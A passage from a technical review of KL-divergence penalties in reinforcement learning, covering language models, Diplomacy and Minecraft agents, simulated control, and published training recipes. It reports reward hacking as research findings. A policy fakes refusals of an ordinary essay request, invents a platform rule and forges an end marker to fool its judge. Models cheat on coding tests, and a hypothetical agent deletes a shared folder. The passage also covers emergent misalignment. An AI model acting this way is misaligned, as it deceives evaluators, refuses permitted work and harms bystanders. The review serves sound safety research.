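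Policies trained on the reasoning judges seemed to do much better because the gold judge's scores kept rising too, but the team read the answers and found that the policy had learned to fool the gold judge as well. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, the policy refused and claimed that platform rules forbade writing essays. It then wrote a fake end-of-response marker, praised its own refusal, and made up a rule banning exactly what the user had requested. The gold judge accepted this as a correct refusal. The team found the same strategy throughout the 100 examples they inspected. In a public test of creative writing with GPT-4.1 as the judge, this policy beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

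A rising gold score is therefore weak evidence that a policy behaves well, whether or not its training included a penalty. Liu and colleagues ran their β sweep only with a direct-scoring judge and left the penalty out by default, so the experiment does not show whether a penalty would have prevented the fake refusals. Fake refusals seem a fair test case for the penalty, since the original Llama model would presumably almost never write them.

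### Agents that operate phones and websites

*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small penalty did help when training agents to operate phones and websites by looking at the screen. The policy learned from recorded demonstrations and never operated a live device during training. At each step, it saw a recorded screen and chose an action, such as tapping a button. Most of the reward depended on matching the recorded action, even though other actions may also be correct on the same screen. The penalty's reference was the model after it had learned to imitate the demonstrations.

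The team compared runs with no penalty to runs with β = 0.001 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Training reward rose almost identically with and without the penalty. Without it, however, the policy's choices became much less varied, and its performance worsened during training on both recorded test screens and a live phone simulator. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter model at several values of β. Before reinforcement learning, this model completed 13.0% of the simulator's tasks.

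| β | Tasks completed on the phone simulator | Right action on recorded screens, one try | Right action, best of four tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.7% | 49.8% | 58.0% |
| 0.001 | 25.2% | 55.8% | 65.8% |
| 0.01 | 21.7% | 51.5% | 64.8% |
| 0.05 | 20.0% | 49.8% | 66.1% |

Training without the penalty still improved on the starting model. On the simulator, the penalty helped only at its smallest nonzero value, but on recorded screens every nonzero β clearly raised the best-of-four score. The reported percentages fit a test of 115 tasks, so the gap between β = 0 and β = 0.001 would be four tasks. A similar pair of runs that started from ordinary imitation training showed the same gap, 20.9% with the penalty against 17.4% without it, so the benefit is probably real but not large. On recorded websites, the model trained without the penalty was slightly more accurate on the first try (43.8%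 against 42.7%).

Yang and colleagues also argue that the penalty makes tests on recordings better at predicting success on a live device. Across saved versions of the models, the correlation between recorded-test scores and live success was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without. The reported p-values imply about 14 versions in each group, which is too few to be confident that the correlations differ.

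Their theoretical explanation is that a mistake early in a task takes the agent to screens that the recordings never covered, where it makes more mistakes. They prove that the chance of success is at least

1 − H × C × (share of wrong actions)

where H is the maximum number of steps and C is the largest factor by which the policy visits any screen more often than the recordings do. A limit on the divergence also limits C. The bound explains the direction of the effect but gives no useful numbers. Even with C = 1, a task of 20 steps has a guaranteed chance of success only if fewer than 5% of actions are wrong. The best model in the table missed the recorded action about 44% of the time, although some of those misses were probably valid alternatives.

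The team calls the decline without a penalty a form of reward hacking. It resembles overfitting more than cheating, since the policy learned to copy particular recorded taps and had no live checker to exploit. Imitating the demonstrations was also close to what the designers wanted, so pulling the policy back toward the imitation-trained model was likely to help.

### Rewards for a model's own confidence

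In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used four rewards to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to write programs. These rewards need no tests or human labels because they are given for confidence. Self-certainty measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform. Token entropy rewards probabilities concentrated on a few tokens, and trajectory entropy rewards a high average log-probability for the tokens the model wrote. Probability disparity is the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens.

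All four rewards raised the share of correct programs at first and then damaged the model. Its answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to around 1,000 or less by step 100, with little of the reasoning that hard problems need. The team also ran each reward with a penalty of β = 0.005. The table shows each run's final accuracy and answer length.

| Reward | No penalty | β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 9.3%, about 600 tokens | 13.0%, about 1,460 tokens |
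| Token entropy | 13.9%, about 8,100 tokens | 12.7%, about 1,040 tokens |
| Trajectory entropy | 13.9%, about 8,000 tokens | 14.2%, about 1,170 tokens |
| Probability disparity | 13.3%, about 8,180 tokens | 14.1%, about 1,170 tokens |

The apparent benefit for self-certainty is hard to interpret because the penalised run ended at step 80 and the unpenalised run at step 200. In the other three runs without a penalty, the answers grew until they reached the limit of 8,192 tokens, with almost no variation left. The penalty prevented this, but the answers became short instead, possibly because divergence accumulates only over tokens that the policy writes, so a short answer has fewer places to differ from the reference. The penalty changed the form of the collapse and delayed some of it. Accuracy rose slightly for two rewards and fell for another.

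The KL penalty directly opposes the confidence rewards. It includes a reward for varied output, as Ziegler and colleagues' experiments showed, while the confidence rewards encourage the model to remove variety. At a β of 0.005, the confidence reward was much stronger than the penalty. When Jin and colleagues instead rewarded programs for passing tests, the model avoided collapse without a penalty. After 100 steps, its accuracy was 15.4% and its answers were about 5,300 tokens long. Models with 4 and 7 billion parameters also lost variety and shortened their answers under the confidence rewards, so the problem was not limited to the smallest model.

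### Holding a model to a safe reference

Betley and colleagues (2025) showed that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden security holes later suggested self-harm in answer to an ordinary lifestyle question. This is a practical risk for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because the harm may not be visible in the customer's data.

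Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested five ways to prevent emergent misalignment during fine-tuning. One added a KL penalty toward the original, safe model to the ordinary loss for imitating the customer's examples, with the divergence computed on those same examples. The overhead is small when fine-tuning changes only a set of add-on weights, because switching them off gives the reference model. They tested the defences on four datasets known to cause the problem, covering code, law, medicine and security, and on harmless tasks.

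The penalty was quite effective against emergent misalignment, and the models stayed coherent, but it also hindered learning in general. Models did poorly on a synthetic arithmetic task that required answers unlike those of the original model, and they largely failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the customer's data. Kaczér and colleagues note that the penalty opposes every kind of change, harmful or not. This may explain some of its protection, because a model that never learns to write insecure code cannot generalise from that behaviour.

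The best overall method in their comparison mixed ordinary safe examples into the training data. They selected examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the safe model did, and left out refusals, which had made the answers less coherent. This method let the model learn its task while preventing most of the broad misbehaviour. They also report a finding by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that a small amount of further training without the KL penalty brings the broad misalignment back. A company could therefore lose the protection if a later stage of fine-tuning omits the penalty.

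Two other proposals try to make the penalty more selective. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) gives each training example its own divergence limit, keeping the model close to the safe reference on high-risk examples and letting it change more on low-risk ones. This requires identifying the risky examples in advance, which is difficult when harmless-looking data can cause the problem. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies the penalty only to a separate set of safety examples, not to the customer's data. It uses KL(reference ‖ policy), the reverse of the usual order, so it penalises a model for losing the safe model's usual answers but only weakly for adopting ones that the safe model almost never gives.

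These defences use a reference model that developers have already trained to be safe. Kaczér and colleagues describe models fresh from pretraining as erratic and often unsafe. Success with these defences is evidence that a penalty can preserve behaviour from earlier training, but weaker evidence that it can preserve the human-derived prior in a pretrained model without safety training.

### Why the results differ

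| Study | What training rewarded | Penalty strengths | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Score from a small reward model | Several | Earlier stop on the same curve |
| Liu and colleagues | Score from a model judge | 0.001 to 0.1 | Similar hacking at every strength |
| Yang and colleagues | Match with a recorded action | 0.001 to 0.05 | Small gain at 0.001, none on live tasks above it |
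| Jin and colleagues | The model's own confidence | 0.005 | Collapse changed form or came later |
| Kaczér and colleagues | Imitation of a customer's examples | One defence among five | Much less broad misbehaviour, less learning |

Much of the difference in results comes from the reward. A penalty can help when the reward is roughly right and training overfits to its details, as with the recorded taps. It can do little when the reward keeps rising as the model moves away from the reference toward harmful behavior, as with the confidence rewards. With the reliable reward from the programming tests, the model remained stable over a short run without any penalty.

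Values of β are hard to compare across studies. A β of 0.005 can be a strong or weak penalty depending on the scale of the reward, whether the algorithm divides scores by their standard deviation, and whether it sums or averages the divergence. Gao and colleagues' experiment suggests reporting the divergence a policy reached, though this is comparable only between runs that use the same optimisation method.

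All of the episodes were short. The policies wrote one answer or one program, or chose one action on a recorded screen, and even the phone agents took at most 20 steps when tested on the simulator. Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher, whose conversations ran to at most 512 tokens, is one of the few controlled cases in which a policy acted over several turns. A coding agent may write a hundred thousand tokens before it receives a reward, so it has far more places to diverge from the pretrained model and more chances to find a shortcut.

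The penalty worked best when the designers wanted to keep most of the reference model's behaviour, as with the safe model and, to a lesser degree, the imitator of recorded taps. If the reference already cheats on hard programming tasks more often than it solves them, penalizing divergence from it makes the cheating harder to train away. An experiment could test this by measuring how often the reference uses each exploit before training, then checking whether the penalty suppresses rare exploits better than common ones.

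### What the studies measured

Almost none of these experiments measured harm to bystanders or other effects outside the task. Gao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used a stronger model to judge outputs, Jin and colleagues counted programs that passed their tests, and Yang and colleagues counted correct actions and completed tasks. A phone agent that deleted someone's photos while completing its task would count as a success unless the checker tested for missing photos.

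The work on emergent misalignment comes closest, since it tests models on questions unrelated to the training task. But it measures written answers, and a model that gives considerate answers can still run a careless command at a terminal. In the disk example, the relevant measurement is the number of other people's files that survive at each value of β.

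## Experiments: agents in games, driving and simulated control

Researchers were penalising agents in games and simulators for departing from human play years before language models learned to operate computers. These agents may take thousands of actions in an episode. The reference policy is often trained to imitate people, so it has the same role as the pretrained model. The penalty preserved human habits that helped the agents earn reward, but there is much less evidence that it preserved habits that did not affect reward.

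### Playing Diplomacy with people

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They reveal their orders at the same time and nearly always need allies, since one player's units can support another's moves. In the no-press version, players cannot talk, so they can signal their intentions only through moves.

Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, produces very strong play in two-player games such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss. But in games that reward cooperation, the copies can settle on conventions that no person shares. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the convention that human drivers already use.

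They measured this problem in no-press Diplomacy by checking how often an agent's most probable order for a unit matched the order a person had given. An agent trained by self-play from a random start matched 29.1% of orders, and one whose self-play began from a network trained on human games matched 37.8%. They judged both results poor.

The remedy was a KL penalty in the search that the agent runs before each move. The search considers up to 30 likely actions for every player and repeatedly shifts each player's probabilities toward actions that do well against the others. It subtracts λ times the divergence from a network trained to imitate human players, so λ has the same role as β. At λ = 0.1, the agent matched human orders about as often as the imitating network did, and against six copies of that network it scored 1.4 times as much as the network itself did. At λ = 0.001, it scored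 about 5% higher than the same kind of search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% better.

Results in chess and Go show that a network trained to imitate human players is not always the most accurate available model of human play. The standard tree search for these games approximately solves a KL-penalised problem, and one setting controls how strongly the search follows the imitating network. A chess network trained on players rated about 1900 predicted 53.2% of such players' moves. Adding search raised this to 54.3% at a moderate setting but lowered it to 52.4% at the setting that followed the network least. In Go, accuracy was 57.8% without search, 58.5% at the moderate setting and 57.1% at the weakest. Strong players plan ahead, and the imitating networks capture this badly, so a little optimisation brought the model closer to human play, while more took it further away.

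In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the penalty during training too, with a fixed human-imitating reference and no decay in λ. Their agent, Diplodocus, drew a λ for each player from a small set, so it learned to plan for players ranging from close imitators of humans to almost pure reward-seekers. One version drew from 0.0001 and 0.1, the other from 0.01 and 0.1.

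During play, Diplodocus chose its own moves with λ = 0.0001 after the first turn. Game scores run from 0 to 1, and under the reward-weighted posterior, one extra percentage point of expected score multiplies an action's odds by 1.1 at λ = 0.1 but by e¹⁰⁰ at λ = 0.0001. The penalty therefore put almost no limit on the agent's own choices, although the agent still had to pick from 30 actions to which its trained network gave high probability. It used the human-derived prior mainly to predict the other players.

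| Agent | Pull toward human play in training | Average score against a mix of agents | Average score against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 29% | 26% |
| DNVI | None, but started from human imitation | 15% | Did not play |
| DORA | None, random start | 13% | 13% |

An equal share of the score would be 14.3%, so DNVI gained little from starting with human play. As training continued, DNVI moved away from human play despite starting there, and so did DORA. Diplodocus-High, which was penalized throughout training for departing from a human policy, kept predicting human moves well and still improved its score.

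The scores against people come from a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six anonymous human players. Diplodocus-High ranked first and Diplodocus-Low third among the 43 participants who played at least five games, and DORA ranked 32nd. The standard errors are too large to show that Diplodocus beats the best humans. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and each named a version of it as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

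Much of the benefit may come from training among human-like players. Another agent, BRBot, trained with no penalty on its own play while the other six players followed the human-imitating network. It averaged 23% in the tournament, which was not clearly different from Diplodocus's result. A Diplomacy agent that ignores human conventions loses points when the other players respond as people would. An agent that deletes a shared folder faces no similar loss unless its training environment includes a colleague who objects.

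### Skills and habits in Minecraft

AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, began self-play from policies trained on human games, with a KL penalty for moving away from those policies. According to Jacob and colleagues, its developers used the penalty to "aid in exploration and to preserve strategic diversity". Bakhtin and colleagues note that researchers have typically used such penalties for exploration and efficient learning rather than for cooperation with people.

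OpenAI's Minecraft agent allows a direct comparison of training with and without the KL penalty. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker and colleagues (2022) first trained a network to imitate people in online videos of the game, then trained it further on the opening minutes of play. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward progress toward a diamond pickaxe, which the agent had to make within ten minutes of starting in a new world, or 12,000 steps at 20 steps per second. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of the finished agent, reports 70,000 hours of video and more than 230,000 hours of game time in reinforcement learning.

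The KL penalty pulled the agent toward a frozen copy of its policy from before reinforcement learning, to keep it from forgetting skills it would need later. An agent that hasn't yet found diamonds gets no reward for knowing how to mine them, so training can erase the skill before the agent needs it. Without the penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes. With it, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, collected diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%.

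*AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives an example of the foresight that the agent inherited from human players, who tend not to leave behind a tool they will need later, such as a crafting table, even when no immediate reward depends on it. Reinforcement learning that started directly from the broad video-trained network failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe, and the researchers suspected that this was because the agent did not craft items. Starting instead from the network trained on the opening minutes of play avoided the problem, since people reliably make crafting tables and simple tools then.

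Two later projects that trained agents from the same Minecraft network used similar penalty strengths. *Auto MC-Reward* (2023) set the coefficient to 0.125, partly so that the agent would keep its ability to dig horizontal tunnels. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) started at 0.1 and multiplied the coefficient by 0.999 at each iteration, which halves it about every 700 iterations. The decay was meant to let the agent reach an optimal policy once the risk of early forgetting had passed.

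This schedule makes sense if the prior only supplies useful skills, but it is dangerous if the prior also restrains the agent. In the disk example, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the share of careless plans from 60% to 99.6%.

*GROOT* (2023) later tested the Minecraft agent before and after reinforcement learning on a wider set of tasks. Afterward, the agent could no longer do most tasks outside the path to diamonds and was worse at exploring, which suggests that it lost much of what the reward did not require. The comparison did not vary the KL penalty, so it cannot show whether a stronger one would have preserved those abilities. But it does show that a KL penalty can help an agent learn a long and difficult task while its other human-derived abilities deteriorate.

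### When the reference is wrongly certain

The penalty can also do harm in situations the reference policy has learned nothing about. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated walking robots and a robotic hand doing tasks such as opening a door. Their reference policies learned from expert demonstrations and gave a normal distribution over actions, with a mean and variance that depended on the situation.

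The reference policy's variance collapsed toward zero away from the demonstrations, where it should have grown because the policy has no evidence about what the expert would do. The main term in the KL penalty is the squared difference between the two policies' means divided by twice the reference's variance. When the means differ by one unit, this term is 0.5 nats for a standard deviation of 1, but 5,000 nats for a standard deviation of 0.01. The penalty then pulls the agent strongly toward a poor guess, and training becomes slow and unstable.

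Cohen and colleagues worried that an imitator gives reckless actions too much probability in new situations. Rudner and colleagues found that an imitator can also be overconfident in one bad action and give all the others too little probability. They replaced the reference policy with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain far from its data, and report much better results than earlier methods on a range of these tasks. They studied continuous movements, and a language model's uncertainty over tokens may behave differently.

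### Penalising where an agent goes

Small changes in an agent's actions can add up to a large change in the situations it reaches. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore argue that the penalty should apply to those situations. One of their examples is a simulated highway with an on-ramp, where a learned policy controls a few cars. The other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving. The designers want short journeys but reward high average speed, which is correlated with short journeys in ordinary traffic.

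A car trained on speed alone stops on the on-ramp and never moves again. Average speed rises because the cars on the highway no longer have to let anyone merge, but the drivers behind the stopped car wait indefinitely. The reference policy learned by imitating the driving model rather than recorded human drivers, so it can carry over only the human habits in that model. Still, drivers who follow that model almost never stop forever on a ramp.

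Laidlaw and colleagues define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward in the situations that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference does. They describe where a policy goes by its occupancy measure, the share of time it spends in each state taking each action:

occupancy(s, a) = (1 − γ) × E[ Σ γᵗ × 1{the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t} ]

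The discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1.

The proof that action penalties can fail uses a construction like this one. An agent starts in a good state and at each step has a 1% chance of slipping permanently into a bad one. With γ = 0.99, the reference policy spends about half its discounted time in the bad state. A policy that doubles the chance to 2% spends about two thirds of its time there, although the two policies differ by only 0.004 nats at each step before the slip. If the proxy rewards the bad state, the second policy can score higher than the reference on the penalised objective while earning less true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this can happen for almost any penalty on the average divergence between action distributions.

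The proof averages the divergence over time. Summed over the run with the same discounting, the divergence is about 0.13 nats for the policy in the example. This sum is always at least as large as the KL divergence between the two occupancy measures, because the sequence of actions and events in a run determines which states it visits. A strict limit on the sum therefore also limits how far the visited states can shift. But it also restricts harmless changes, such as a terser style, that a penalty on states alone can leave unpenalized.

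Laidlaw and colleagues also replace the KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own visits, of the ratio of the two occupancies minus one. The Rényi divergence of order 2 equals ln(1 + χ²), so this penalty shares the Rényi penalty's sensitivity to rare extremes. Their main theorem is

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) ]

where r is the correlation between the two rewards under the reference, and each gain is the improvement over the reference in units of that reward's standard deviation. At r = 0.8, a proxy gain of one unit guarantees some true gain only if χ² is below about 2.8.

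The bound protects against doing worse than the reference but does not guarantee improvement. In some environments, its right-hand side cannot exceed zero even though a better policy exists. The policy must also avoid any state that the reference never visits, because visiting one would make the χ² divergence infinite.

To apply the penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues run the policy and the reference in the simulator and train a discriminator network to tell their states apart. The discriminator's output approximates the log of the ratio between the two occupancies, and training subtracts a penalty based on that ratio from the reward.

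They tested the method on traffic and four other problems:

- In a pandemic simulator, the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. The reference imitates hand-written strategies and strategies that real governments used.
- In a simulation of diabetes, the agent gives insulin, and the proxy puts too much weight on its price.
- In a small grid, a robot waters tomatoes, and standing in a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered.
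- A language model of 1.4 billion parameters trains on a small reward model's scores, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward.

The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with each kind of penalty at its best strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
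|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The ordinary penalty on actions prevented the worst outcome in every environment, but it hardly improved on the reference in the pandemic task and did slightly worse than the reference in the glucose task. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the reference, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The occupancy penalty responds to the glucose levels themselves, and it came close to the −43.4 scored by an agent trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, training on the true reward reached −2.65, far better than any penalised agent, so staying near the reference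 gave up a large amount of reward there.

Choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, which a real developer would not have. Laidlaw and colleagues derive a recommended strength from theory, but it depends on r, and estimating r also requires some measurement of the true reward. But their occupancy and χ² penalties worked over a wider range of strengths than KL penalties on actions, so a poorly chosen strength does less harm.

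### When no penalty strength works

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, June 2026) questions whether a suitable penalty strength exists at all. It compares three policies in each of four small grid worlds. The frozen policy learned in a safe version of the world, where it could not hack the reward, and then stopped learning. The hacking policy was trained on the faulty reward, and the desired policy on the true one. For each of ten random seeds, the paper tests whether any strength of occupancy penalty toward the frozen policy would rank the desired policy above the other two.

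This can be impossible. Suppose the frozen policy earns an observed reward of 0, the desired policy earns 1 at a divergence of 1, and the hack earns 3 at a divergence of 1.5. The desired policy beats the frozen one only if the penalty strength is below 1, and it beats the hack only if the strength is above 4.

The table gives the share of seeds in which at least one strength worked. The team turned each trained agent into a partly random policy in two ways, by choosing higher-valued actions more often or by taking the best action except for a 5% chance of a random one.

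| Grid world | Graded choice, χ² | Graded choice, KL | Best action with 5% noise, χ² | Best action with 5% noise, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Absent Supervisor | 100% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Tomato Watering | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A suitable strength existed in 42 of 160 cases overall, a generous count because the strength could differ from seed to seed. In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for collecting a rock from −1 to +10, and no penalty weak enough to allow the desired behaviour could outweigh such a large false reward.

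These results don't contradict Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees only that a policy with a positive bound beats the reference. The test also ranked three finished policies rather than training new agents with the penalty. Such training might find a fourth policy that improves on the frozen one without hacking. The choice of reference probably matters too. Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato robot started from a policy trained on the true reward, with a 10% chance of random actions, so it needed to change only a little to improve. The frozen policies had learned in a different version of the world and needed to change more.

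Opryshko and colleagues also compared the penalty with their own method, which needs no reference policy. Before learning from a new experience, the agent predicts how it would behave with and without that experience, scores both using the reward it has learned so far, and rejects the experience if learning from it would lower the score. This performed about as well as training on the true reward in all seven tasks. However, it needs early data free of hacking, and the tomato task also required a world model unaffected by the false appearance. They acknowledge that the method can fail when the learned reward already favours the hack.

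### What carries over to language agents

Laidlaw and colleagues expected action penalties and occupancy penalties to diverge once developers trained language agents over many turns or with tools. Whether this happens depends on what counts as a state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two KL penalties are equal for a model that only writes text, because each sequence of tokens leads to its own state. The penalties are also equal for an agent at a terminal if its state is the full transcript, because each transcript has only one history and the tools' outputs cancel out as before. An occupancy penalty on transcripts would therefore add nothing to an action penalty.

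A developer would benefit only if the state described what the agent has changed, such as which files remain on the server. Nobody could list all the possible states, but the discriminator needs only examples from both models. If the policy often deletes the shared folder and the pretrained model rarely does, a missing folder helps the discriminator identify which model acted on the server. The penalty could then discourage the deletion even if nobody had thought to mention the folder.

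The discriminator would also flag successful outcomes as unusual. If the pretrained model seldom frees the disk, the penalty discourages leaving the server with plenty of free space, which is the result the user asked for. On the hard programming task, where the pretrained model cheats a thousand times more often than it solves the problem, states with honest solutions would look more unusual than states with cheating solutions.

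The developer would also need to run the pretrained model in the same environment throughout training, and the model would have to be competent enough to reach the later stages of a task. A list of files would still miss an email the agent sent or a service it interrupted, so someone would have to decide in advance which kinds of consequences to record.

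## Survey of published recipes: who still uses the penalty

Researchers who trained Diplomacy and Minecraft agents kept the KL penalty because it helped their agents win, but many language model developers have since decided that it limits their models' performance. The penalty was standard in reinforcement learning for language models in 2024. By 2026, several prominent recipes for outcome-based training had left it out. DeepSeek kept it for its reasoning model but periodically replaced the reference model with a newer copy of the policy.

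### Why developers dropped it

Most of these recipes build on GRPO, which credits each answer relative to others for the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.04. DeepSeek trained an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, sampling 64 answers of at most 1,024 tokens per question and scoring them with a reward model. The paper describes the penalty as the standard way to limit over-optimisation of a reward model.

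DeepSeek kept the KL penalty in the objective for its general-purpose model, described in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used it again in *DeepSeek-R1* to train reasoning models, including R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning.

Two months later, a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong removed the penalty. In *DAPO* (2025), they argue that a model learning to reason at length can move far from its initial distribution, so a term that holds it near that distribution is unnecessary. This is a reason to expect the penalty to interfere with learning, but their argument does not distinguish the changes that long reasoning requires from unwanted ones. Their method scored 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 30% for their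 first GRPO run. They list the gain from each of their techniques, but not the gain from removing the penalty.

Another reason to drop the penalty is that the frozen model has to score every token the policy samples, which takes memory and computation. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) drops the KL term "for simplicity and memory saving".

For GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model built for long coding tasks, the GLM-5 team (2026) adapted an existing method called IcePop and removed its KL term "to accelerate RL improvement". They give no comparison alongside that statement. The β in their formula, set to 2, is a threshold for discarding tokens and is unrelated to the KL penalty. Lambert reports that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 also have no KL penalty and no reference policy.

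*TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on agents. The team, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington, included Lambert and trained models with 2 to 27 billion parameters to work at a command line. Runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but lowered the reward overall, so the final recipe sets β to 0. The paper reports no figures for this trial. According to Lambert, the Ai2 code they built on still offers a fixed β of 0.05.

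Yang and colleagues' phone and website agents, which trained on recorded actions, are an exception and kept a small penalty.

| Recipe | Date | β | Reference model | Purpose of the penalty, or reason for dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | 2024 | 0.04 | Instruction-tuned model, with resets in an iterative version | Limit over-optimisation of a reward model |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | Kept as a hyperparameter | Moving: periodically replaced by the latest policy | Limit drift from a recent policy |
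| DAPO | 2025 | 0 | None | Reasoning models move far from their start |
| Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization | 2025 | 0 | None | Simplicity and memory |
| GUI-Libra (Yang and colleagues) | 2026 | 0.001 to 0.005 | Model trained to imitate demonstrations | Keep the policy's choices varied |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 0 | None during reward training | Faster improvement |
| Kimi K2 to K3, according to Lambert | Up to 2026 | 0 | None | Not given in his account |
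| TMAX | 2026 | 0 | None | Higher reward without it |

The table has no entry for a current model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenAI described its use of the penalty in detail for GPT-2 and InstructGPT, but the DAPO team complained in 2025 that the announcement of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, concealed key details of its training. The published recipes therefore don't show whether the most capable agents are trained with the penalty, only that competitive reasoning models and agents can be built without it.

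### What a β of 0.04 charges

As in Liu and colleagues' GRPO runs, an answer that scores one standard deviation above its group can offset about 1/β nats of divergence over the whole answer, or 25 nats at DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04. The formula printed for DeepSeek-R1 doesn't average the credit or the penalty over the answer's tokens, so the tradeoff between them is the same.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the reward from the calculation. If 64 episodes of the disk task split evenly between the careful and careless plans, the careless plan scores one standard deviation above the average and the careful plan one below, whether deleting the shared folder frees twice as much space or 1% more. At β = 0.04, that gap of two standard deviations offsets 50 nats of KL, while always deleting the folder adds only 4.61. If only one of the 64 episodes is careless, the gap is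 about eight standard deviations, which offsets about 200 nats.

By this measure, the penalty could outweigh the credit only if the reference model deleted the folder less than about once in 5 × 10²¹ episodes. The penalty acts alone when all the episodes in a group earn the same reward, because the credit is then zero. If every episode deletes the folder, the penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference model until careful episodes reappear. The DAPO team and Ivison and colleagues discard such groups to make training more efficient, so restoring the penalty would have no effect on those groups.

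The same β restricts a change of style much more. If a new way of reasoning adds 0.1 nats of divergence per token, the total over a 1,024-token answer is about 100 nats, and at β = 0.04 the penalty is about four standard deviations of reward. DAPO allows answers of up to 20,480 tokens, and at that length the penalty for the same change is about 82 standard deviations. This is probably a large part of why the penalty slowed the training of reasoning models.

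GRPO's way of computing the penalty may weaken it further against rare acts. In InstructGPT's recipe, the developers subtracted the penalty from the reward. DeepSeekMath adds it directly to the training loss and estimates it at each sampled token as

ρ − ln ρ − 1, where ρ = reference probability / policy probability

Over the policy's own samples, this averages to KL(policy ‖ reference), as it should. But training follows the slope of the estimate, and if the software differentiates the formula only at the tokens already sampled, the pull on each token's log-probability is

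β × (1 − ρ)

If the policy picks the shared folder half the time and the reference picks it one time in a hundred, the pull is 0.98β. If the reference picks it one time in a million, the pull is 0.999998β. The pull never exceeds β, however rarely the reference picks the folder. A penalty in the reward would instead keep growing logarithmically as the reference's probability of picking the folder fell.

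Averaged over the policy's samples, these pulls give the gradient of KL(reference ‖ policy), the divergence in the opposite direction. This penalty keeps some probability on what the reference usually does, but, as in the disk example, it barely resists behavior that the reference almost never shows. For small shifts in style, the two versions of the penalty are about equally strong. An engineer who restores the KL term in a GRPO recipe should therefore check which divergence the code minimizes.

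### Limits on each step

Developers who dropped the penalty still limit how fast the policy changes, but they measure the change from the copy of the policy that generated the latest training episodes. PPO and GRPO impose this limit, called a trust region, by clipping. Once an update has raised a successful token's probability by a set proportion, usually 20%, raising it more does not improve the objective.

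The DAPO team found even this limit too strict for unlikely tokens. Under a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the credit stops, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. In their early runs the policy quickly lost variety, and they thought the limit was holding back unlikely tokens that would have kept it exploring. They raised the upper limit to 28% and left the lower one at 20%. The GLM-5 team used the same values for reasoning tasks.

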